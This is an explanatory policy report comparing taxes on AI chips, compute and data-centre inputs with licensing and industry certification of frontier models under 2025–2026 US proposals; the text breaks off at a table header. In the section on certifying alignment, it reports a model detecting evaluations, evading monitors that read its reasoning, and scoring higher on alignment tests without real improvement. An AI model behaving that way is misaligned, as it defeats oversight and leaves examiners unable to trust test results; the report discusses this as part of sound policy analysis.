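# Taxing AI Chips and Data-Centre Inputs as an Alternative to Licensing Models

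## Charging for AI's inputs or approving its models

Governments can regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by licensing models or by imposing a levy on the inputs used to produce them. Under a licensing law, a company may not train or release a model (the finished program that answers questions or writes code) until a regulator gives permission. The permission may depend on alignment certification, an expert finding that the model behaves as intended and is safe enough to release. An input levy is a tax, tariff or other charge on the chips, computing time, electricity or water that AI companies use, regardless of which model they use them for.

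Both ideas aim mainly at frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. Training one takes a very large amount of computing power, or compute, which is measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The research group Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI data centers*, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took around 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do the same work.

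Since 2023 American legislators and officials have proposed or passed both levies on AI's inputs and requirements that models be approved. People who prefer levies tend to argue that a levy can serve the same purpose as certification, and that certification by experts favours established companies. Evidence on the first claim is mostly indirect, because governments introduced most current levies to raise revenue or serve trade policy, not to make models safer.

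### From chip factory to user

The supply chain starts with a chip designer such as Nvidia. A factory then makes the chips. The most advanced ones are usually made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, which depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Server makers pack the chips into racks, which go into data centres. Most of the largest data centres belong to hyperscalers, the few companies that run them on the greatest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. A developer either uses its own data centre, as Google does, or rents space in someone else's, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The developer trains the model there, and similar chips then run it each time someone asks it a question.

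| Stage | Where a levy can attach | Where a licence can attach |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | Sale or import of chips | – |
| Data centre | Electricity, water, rented computing time | – |
| Training run | Number of operations | Permission to train |
| Finished model | – | Permission to release |
| Use | Computing time, amount of output | Conditions on particular uses |

Wherever a levy is applied, someone can avoid it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) examines the options. A charge on tokens, the word fragments companies use to meter a model's output, does not cover training. A sales tax on rented computing time does not cover companies that own their data centres, which are the biggest ones. An electricity tax at the site covers both training and use, but the operator gets the bill, and how much the developer ends up paying depends on the rent. Economists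 use the term incidence for who bears a tax once prices have adjusted.

A licence can apply at fewer stages than a charge on inputs, and the later stages leave gaps. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that rules on release and use cannot be enough for the most severe risks. A single copy of a model runs on few chips, so nobody can reliably find all the copies once they spread. Someone can also steal a model that its developer never released, and the developer's staff may use a model long before the public does.

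### Four properties of compute

The case for governing AI through its inputs comes largely from that same 2024 paper. In it, Sastry and colleagues from OpenAI, the University of Cambridge and other institutions identified four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent.

Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* used satellite images and building permits to cover an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites, by September 2026. Identifying who is using the chips is harder than finding the building, and Epoch's researchers often do not know for sure.

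Computing power is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, and two users cannot have the same chip's time at once. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm without taking it away from its first owner. Computing power is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory.

The last property of AI chips is that few firms make them. Sastry and colleagues reported that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs (the graphics chips that do much of AI's computing), and that TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing at the most advanced process sizes in 2020. The design figure is now dated. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for itself, with the combined computing power of two million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest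 work*. A levy based only on Nvidia's price list would miss those chips.

Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all four properties, but rated trained models, which licences cover, low on detectability and quantifiability. In *Call to tag and track high end AI chips*, Flaherty quotes Haydn Belfield, one of the paper's lead authors, as saying that governing models as companies deploy them "could prove futile, like chasing shadows".

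All this is good evidence that a state could collect an input levy, but much weaker evidence that it should prefer one. Sastry and colleagues discuss measures such as a register of chips, compulsory reports of large training runs, and locks that several parties must open before a risky run can start. These would help a licensing office at least as much as a tax office, since the hard part of enforcing a licence is finding the people who never applied for one. They also warn that some specialised models are dangerous despite using little compute. A levy would barely affect such models, and a licensing rule that applies only above a compute threshold (a set number of operations) would miss them too.

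### What a large data centre costs

How much a levy affects a developer depends on which input it applies to. Data-centre size is usually measured in gigawatts of power capacity, and one gigawatt is about what Seattle draws on average. Epoch AI estimates the typical cost of building a gigawatt of server capacity at $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including land, buildings, cooling and power equipment.

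Other estimates differ by billions of dollars. In June 2026, the research firm Bernstein estimated that data centres with Nvidia's Vera Rubin system cost $47.3 billion per gigawatt, according to Bu in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. By October, its estimates ranged from $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion depending on the type of chip, and Vera Rubin was the most expensive, the Chinese financial site Eastmoney reported in *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026).

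GPUs make up less than half of the hardware cost. In Bernstein's June breakdown, a Vera Rubin rack costs about $9.1 million, of which its 72 GPUs account for $3.96 million and memory and storage for another $3.2 million. A levy on "AI chips" could therefore have a base of about $14 billion per gigawatt if it covers only the GPUs, or $32 billion if it covers the assembled racks.

Epoch AI's separate model of running costs spreads the cost of construction over the life of the equipment and comes to about $8.5 billion a year for one gigawatt. Its assumptions about power (71% average use, a 14% overhead for cooling and the like, and 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour) imply an electricity bill of about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. Bernstein's electricity figure is higher, at $1.3 billion a year, because it assumes a price of 15 cents and round-the-clock running. That is still only a sixth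 of the equipment's annual depreciation of $7.9 billion.

Water costs even less. According to Epoch, US data centres together directly used about 17.4 billion gallons in 2023. At an assumed price of one cent a gallon, that water would cost $174 million, around 2% of the yearly cost of a single gigawatt site.

The burden of a 10% levy would therefore vary widely by input. The table multiplies Epoch's construction figures by its conversion factors (0.24 for hardware, 0.13 for facilities), which turn a purchase price into a yearly cost with interest. The results are rough because the two Epoch models do not match exactly.

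| A 10% levy on | Paid at purchase | Cost per year, one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and network equipment | $3 billion | $720 million |
| Buildings, land, cooling and power equipment | $1.4 billion | $180 million |
| Electricity | – | $59 million |

A tax on electricity would have to more than double the price of power to cost as much as the hardware levy. Even a doubling would change Epoch's yearly total by much less than the uncertainty over how long chips last. That total is about $13 billion if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. A levy meant to change how much compute a developer buys has to fall on hardware or computing time. Charges on power and water make more sense as payment for local damage.

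OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A levy that raised compute rents by 5% would add $2.5 billion. But frontier developers would not pay most of the levy. Epoch roughly estimates that the five with the most resources (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, systems that choose advertisements and videos, work in biology and robotics, and other uses. OpenAI and Anthropic's share is growing, so frontier developers may come to pay a larger share of a flat levy than they would today.

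### Externalities and corrective taxes

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and is not included in the price. Suppose an hour on an AI chip costs $2.00 to supply and sells for that, but adds 30 cents to the electricity bills of people living nearby. A customer who values the hour at $2.10 will buy it, gaining 10 cents while the neighbours lose 30, for a net loss of 20 cents. A 30-cent tax would raise the price to $2.30. That customer would no longer buy the hour, but one who values it at $3.00 still would, and the government could use the 30 cents to repay the neighbours.

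This is a corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920. The right rate equals the harm from one more unit of the activity. Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* uses the same rule to argue against taxing compute. Chip makers improve as they make more chips, and developers learn from each other's training runs, so an extra hour of compute may also benefit others. If that benefit were 40 cents in the example above, it would exceed the harm, and the right policy would be a subsidy of 10 cents.

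A government can at least try to estimate how much data centres add to electricity bills, but nobody has a figure that could serve as a tax rate for the dangers licensing proposals address, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Faivre and Cen, who think AI taxes are worth pursuing, call the expected harm from catastrophic risk inherently speculative. A tax set by guesswork can still slow an activity down, but the government can't know whether it has slowed it too much or too little, which is one reason economists sometimes prefer requiring permission to imposing a tax.

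### The two positions

The argument for levies is that an official can meter chips, hours and kilowatt-hours without judging a model's values, which is an advantage as long as tests of those values are unreliable. A levy also needs no panel of experts that the leading companies could staff or lobby, and start-ups and hyperscalers all pay the same rate. Faivre and Cen add that companies already file tax returns, whereas a new safety regime can force a small firm to hire its first compliance staff.

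The point about panels is only partly right, because legislators still have to define the tax base (what is taxed) and write the exemptions. Faivre and Cen list lobbying at that stage among the weaknesses of AI taxes.

The main reply is that a levy falls on safe and dangerous models alike. Two developers who use the same number of chip-hours owe the same tax, even if one has spent months making its model refuse to help with weapons and the other has not. The careful developer may well owe more, since safety tests also use compute. A developer who pays the tax can also go ahead with a model that a licensing office could have refused.

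One way around this is to use a model's size as a proxy for its danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, would tax training at a rate that rises faster than a model's size, compute and data, so that people use smaller, less dangerous models for everyday work. The tax would work well only if size predicts danger closely, and the link looks loose. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That is under a fifth of Epoch's figure for Grok 4, an older model.

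Supporters of levies can also point out that licensing may be less effective than the reply implies. If examiners cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one, they will refuse the wrong applications or approve everything, and licensing will have little advantage over a levy. Faivre and Cen present taxation as a complement to other controls, and suggest spending some of the revenue on the audits and evaluation tools that examiners would need.

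## Licensing frontier models after a safety review

As of December 2026, no American law requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model. Researchers, senators and the head of OpenAI have all proposed such a rule since 2023. States have passed lighter laws, which require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but don't require official approval.

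### The proposals of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was the most detailed early proposal. Its 24 authors worked at universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued that frontier models need their own rules because dangerous abilities can emerge unnoticed, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is widely available, and models spread quickly.

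They described several ways to enforce safety standards. Developers could certify themselves voluntarily, or a regulator could fine those who broke the rules. The strictest option was a licence, which a developer would receive only after showing compliance. A licence to deploy would work much like drug approval, and the developer would keep it only while the model continued to meet the standards.

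Anderljung and colleagues doubted that a deployment licence would be enough, because a model could be stolen or used internally before release. They suggested a possible second licence for development, which might require a developer to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. They pointed to two American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

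The paper is known as a founding text for licensing, but it argued that licences were justified only for the highest-risk activities and that imposing them on the models of 2023 could be excessive. It also conceded that its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulation, and that nobody yet had a robust set of tests for the standards it proposed.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for safety standards, independent audits and a new agency to license advanced AI. Senator Lindsey Graham supported "an agency that issues a license and can take it away" (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*). By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind, and he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In June 2026 OpenAI moved partly back towards its earlier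 position and called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, as The Decoder reported in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would run the tests.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing in a legislative outline in September 2023. An independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents.

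Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 was narrower. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to start standardised evaluations, some classified, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer who released an advanced model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

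### California and New York

California came closest to passing a strict law. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable.

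SB 1047 would not have required developers to get a licence. They would have judged for themselves whether a model was safe to release, outside auditors would have checked compliance once a year, and the state's attorney general could have sued if a violation did harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. An early version would have created a state office for frontier models, but legislators removed that provision in August 2024.

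Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of what people used them for. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the law could give the public "a false sense of security".

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold at 10^26 FLOP (most of the 2026 Claude models fall below it, according to Kaplan) and puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens lives. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation. A company can release a risky model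 and still largely comply with SB 53 if it publishes an honest account of the model.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and is due to take effect in January 2027.

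### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models before their release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The White House scrapped that draft in May.

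Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using benchmarks that *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) describes as classified. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners" (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). The review mainly covers cybersecurity, so even a thorough one would leave much of a model's behaviour unexamined.

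The order does not require a licence or give the government a veto. The government can still put pressure on a company in other ways. An analyst interviewed by CIO Dive named the Defense Production Act as one way, since it gives the president powers over industry for national defence. By August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats were complaining of "haphazard responses" to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Senator Warner's office, 2026, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*). In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators asked what process and standards the administration used to limit access to advanced models.

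If officials can hold up a model without publishing a standard, developers face much of the uncertainty of a licence without the protections a normal licence gives applicants, such as published criteria and the right to appeal a refusal.

### The Secure AI Act

Warner's own bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Secure AI Act), would make access compulsory. He introduced it on 21 July as S. 5061. The provider of a frontier model would have to give it to the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center at least 21 days before putting it on the market, including its weights (the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model). The provider would also have to enter the model in a public registry.

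The bill covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy, or public health or safety. It contains no compute threshold. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would determine which abilities meet that description. Five federal officials would each choose at least one member, and the commerce secretary would add outside experts, some of them affiliated with AI developers. Members would have to disclose their financial interests and stay out of votes that directly benefit them or their employers.

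After testing, the NSA would send the developer guidance, which the developer could ignore. King & Spalding (2026), in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, call this arrangement "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". They also note that the bill doesn't require a developer to wait for the NSA to finish testing, or specify what happens if the two disagree about the results.

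The penalty for withholding access is at least $100,000 a day. Brockman put OpenAI's 2026 compute budget at $50 billion, which is about $100,000 a minute. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose a higher penalty, but a developer would first get seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. Withdrawal has little effect on a model whose weights are free to download, because people keep the copies they already have.

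The registry must open within 90 days of the law's passage, but the Board has 120 days to hold its first meeting. Developers could therefore have to decide whether their models belong in the registry before the Board has begun to define which models belong there.

A Republican objection blocked Warner's AI safety bill in the Senate, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* on 1 October.

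### Negotiations in Congress since the summer

A separate Senate draft, being negotiated by Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, goes further than Warner's. It would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would also owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The commerce secretary could ask for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

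This is the closest proposal to a licence in the current Congress. A licence would require developers to get approval before releasing a model, whereas under the draft as reported, it seems the government would have to act to block a release. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and they disagreed over who should run the safety tests. By the end of that month the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

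House members have proposed other approaches. A July bill sponsored by Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In June, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Senate draft would also override state laws, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act could lose some or all of their force if it passed.

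Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders in September to oppose that trade. They wanted binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The new Congress meets in January 2027. In *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), AI governance expert Nuala O'Connor told Newsweek that both parties seem to support safety requirements, possibly including independent testing.

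| Measure | Status, December 2026 | Main duty before release | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Safety protocol and risk assessment | Through the courts, in some cases |
| SB 53 | In force | Published framework and report | No |
| RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Voluntary access, up to 30 days | No formal power |
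| Secure AI Act | Blocked in the Senate | NSA access for 21 days | No |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | No agreement on a bill | Duty of care | Yes, subject to the courts |

### What a full licence would require

A licensing law first has to define who needs a licence. A compute threshold is easy to apply but only loosely related to danger. A definition based on abilities targets the right thing but is circular in practice, because someone has to test a model to learn whether the law requires a test. The phrase "could be modified to exhibit" in the Secure AI Act makes this harder, since users can greatly extend a model's abilities after release with extra training and software tools. Read literally, the phrase might cover hundreds of models. A workable law would probably use a crude measure, such as compute or spending, to decide who must report, and tests to decide who needs a licence.

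The regulator then has to decide what to test. Anderljung and colleagues wanted assessments of dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model can help a non-expert make a biological weapon, and of controllability, meaning whether it does what its developer intends and stays under human control. They also wanted outside experts to examine the model, and new assessments whenever people discovered something important after release. A licence would therefore apply to a particular version with particular safeguards. Because developers update their models often, the law would also have to say which updates are big enough to need a new review.

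The candidates so far to judge the review's results are the NSA, which has security clearances and specialises in cyber threats, CAISI, private auditors, and an industry body of the kind the next section covers. Whoever decides would need authority from Congress and reasons that hold up in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines model licensing under American law and concludes that the First Amendment may protect some algorithms and outputs but does not rule out regulation. Administrative law also requires an agency to stay within the powers Congress gave it, and lets a company ask a judge to review a refusal. A regulator that refused a model because its answers seemed evasive in some tests would need to explain why evasiveness showed that the model was dangerous.

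Finally, the law must specify what happens when a model fails or the examiners run out of time. Regulators could refuse to license a model that fails, but Anderljung and colleagues expected many models to be released with added safeguards, such as more training to refuse risky requests. Drug law handles deadlines in two ways. A company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, but it may start a human trial 30 days after applying unless the agency orders a hold. Warner's bill resembles the second rule, but without the power to order a hold.

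A developer whose model failed the review would normally fix it and apply again. This process works well for a bridge or an aircraft, but an AI developer may end up training the model to pass the test instead of making it safer.

### Whether anyone can certify alignment

Dangerous abilities are the easier part to test. If a model writes a working attack on a well-defended network, the examiner knows it has that ability. A failure is less informative, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools, but examiners can at least state what they tried.

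Certifying alignment means showing that a model will not do certain things, across situations that nobody can list in advance. This takes a lot of evidence even under ideal conditions. Suppose an examiner draws 10,000 scenarios at random from those the model will meet in use, and it behaves well in all of them. By the statistical "rule of three", the upper limit on its true failure rate (at 95% confidence) is about three divided by the number of tests, or 3 in 10,000. A model that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail 30,000 times daily. That limit may be tolerable for minor faults, but it is far too high for the rare, catastrophic failures that licensing proposals are about.

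The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as outside it, and there is reason to doubt this of current models. According to the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), the safety document released with the model, Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that detects a test may behave well because it is being tested, and running more scenarios of the same kind won't reveal that.

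Retraining a model after it fails a test may also raise its score without improving its behaviour more broadly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on cases that resembled a particular alignment test. The models scored higher on that test, but separate audits showed no improvement. Other training, such as having the model advise people on ethical dilemmas, carried over much better, so the problem isn't hopeless. But an examiner who saw only the test scores could not have known which kind of training a model had received. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

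Examiners today could honestly certify that they had tried a list of attacks and scenarios for a stated time and found certain faults, but not that a model is aligned. Such a certificate would still be useful, provided that officials and customers don't read it as a guarantee. Newsom's worry about false security applies more strongly to a government seal of approval than it did to SB 1047, which included no such seal.

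### The case for licensing and the feasibility critique

A regulator could refuse to license a model because it gives novices too much help with weapons, or because its developer stores the weights carelessly. It could judge both without a theory of the model's values, so licensing doesn't have to depend on certifying alignment. Unlike a levy, a licence lets the regulator stop one plainly dangerous model and leave the others alone.

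A licence also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which gives companies with billions of dollars at stake a reason to pay for better tests. As the tests improve, the regulator can demand more without a new law, whereas better research does not improve how well a levy distinguishes between models.

Much of this depends on a competent regulator, and Guha and colleagues doubt that the government could build one quickly. In a policy brief, they examine disclosure, registration, licensing and audits, and find that each can fail to prevent the harm it targets or conflict with other public goals. They criticise licensing most, because it needs a dedicated agency, criteria for who must apply and standards for tests before release. They expected setting these up to take months, if not years.

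Finding qualified staff is an obstacle to licensing, since fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government when the brief appeared. Frontier models are also hard to define. Proposals of the time defined them by compute, size or performance, such as a score of at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A developer could avoid a threshold by training several models just below it and combining their outputs. If the rules are vague and companies pay their own auditors, the auditors may approve models without proper scrutiny. Guha and colleagues also warn that licensing could entrench the leading companies by burdening smaller organisations and the safety research they do.

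Their preferred measures are reports of harmful incidents, independent audits under government supervision, and more powers for existing agencies. For some dangers they would regulate something other than AI. For example, a model can't make a pathogen without a laboratory, so tighter rules for laboratories might do more good than rules for models.

AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* discusses a model that took 384 Nvidia chips and 60 days to train. At the rental prices it quotes, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, which a great many organisations could afford. A paper by Steven Koonin for the Hoover Institution adds an international problem, since dozens of countries develop AI and none of them can decide alone what the others build.

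A regulator might also make safety work worse. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates this with a fictional conversation at an AI company. Alice, who works on safety, has spent two months on a danger that the legal standard doesn't mention. Her boss tells her that part of her job is to get the model through the standard checks, which everyone knows are out of date. The story isn't evidence that this would happen, but the situation will be familiar to people who have prepared for an audit.

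Some of these objections have weakened since 2023. The NSA now has a centre for AI security, CAISI has its own AI safety researchers, and the executive order has given officials a reason to practise on unreleased models. Cheap training matters less if the licence applies only to the most capable models, which still take enormous amounts of compute, though much smaller models may later have abilities that require a huge model this year. Foreign models remain a gap, because a national licence could keep them off the domestic market but could not stop developers abroad from building them.

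Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated the staffing problem and recommended hiring experts early, reassessing the rules regularly, and making regulators wait before working for companies they oversaw. In addition to rules for models, they wanted companies that synthesise DNA to screen for dangerous sequences. Guha and colleagues' suggestion about laboratories follows the same reasoning, so the two papers agree more on this point than their conclusions suggest.

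The alternatives that Guha and colleagues favour have made more progress than licensing. Incident reporting is law in California and soon will be in New York. The federal FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours if a model escaped its developer's control, even if it did no damage, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would also have Congress's audit office check each year that AI auditors remain independent of the companies they inspect. A licensing office would need incident records and trustworthy auditors anyway, so Congress could pass these measures first and decide about licences after seeing a few years of results. Waiting is risky because a report reaches the regulator only after something has gone wrong.

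## An industry-backed certification body and the advantage of incumbents

A licensing office would need skilled examiners, and most people who know frontier models well work for the companies that build them. In 2026 several of those companies offered to set up and pay for an examining body. They based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

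FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 member firms, inspects them, and fines or expels those that break the rules. Member fees pay for this work. Nearly every broker who deals with the public has to join. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

The AI version is a useful test of the claim that certification favours incumbents (companies already established when a rule is introduced), because this time incumbents drafted the plan.

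### From Google's white paper to the Hassabis essay

In June 2026 Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggested a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Its precedents included FINRA, state bar associations and the body that oversees the reliability of the North American power grid. According to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, industry would fund FARO and a federal agency would supervise it, while independent and industry representatives would govern it.

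FARO would be a mild regulator. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers would certify themselves before releasing a significantly more capable model. Established audit firms would visit once a year, at first mainly to check whether a company had followed its own stated process.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a more demanding version on 14 July in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A standards body would set benchmarks, and any developer whose model scored above certain thresholds would count as a "Frontier Lab". These labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, the plan would amount to a licence, because every frontier model, including foreign models and those whose weights are free to download,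 would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. Industry would provide most of the money, since good examiners and large-scale tests are expensive. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but Hassabis didn't say how many seats the companies would hold or who would appoint the others. FINRA's bylaws give public members more seats than industry members.

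Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed anything resembling a licence, preferred it to direct government regulation.

The companies did not fully agree on how AI models should be overseen. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases from the agency's first day, while Altman favoured an international forum like the one that monitors nuclear energy. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected any review before release. Pielemeier and colleagues report that he argued the United States could lose its lead through a delay of even a month, and proposed instead giving the government partly trained models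 and technical staff during training.

### The Treasury's version and its collapse

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. According to Bloomberg, the new regulator would report to the SEC (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, Claims Journal, 2026).

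Bessent's plan responded to complaints from two industries. Banks feared cyberattacks by people using AI, and AI companies wanted the government to be more predictable. The month before, Anthropic had temporarily disabled two models because of export controls, and OpenAI had significantly changed one of its own at officials' request. Both companies called the government's demands excessive. The plan did not specify which tests the regulator would run, who would fund it or what exactly the SEC would do.

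Officials circulated a draft executive order in August, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Zuckerberg had raised concerns in a call with President Trump that month. He didn't ask Trump to scrap the plan, but wanted appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). By early September the White House was weighing a FINRA-style body against a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. Companies would run either one, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*.

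Accounts of the failure differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes it to a lack of support inside the administration. The Chinese journalist Li, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Li also reports that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

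OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027, without government oversight. SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself, and its enforcement powers were unclear.

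SAFA would therefore lack the two features that make FINRA a real regulator, compulsory membership and a government supervisor. Critics had worried about this even when the plan still included the government. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Hassabis that the field needed independent audits and a clear path from voluntary to mandatory review. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, argued that such bodies can do narrow jobs but can't replace public oversight. Wheeler made a similar case in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

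### Fixed compliance costs

A certification rule can favour incumbents even if the examiners are honest and the standard is fair, because much of the work costs about the same for any company. A company has to write the safety documents, prepare the model for testing and answer the examiners' questions whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

Suppose all this costs $10 million a year, an illustrative figure because neither Google nor Hassabis gave a price. The table compares this cost with a 10% levy on compute.

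| Yearly compute budget | Certificate | Certificate as share of budget | 10% levy |
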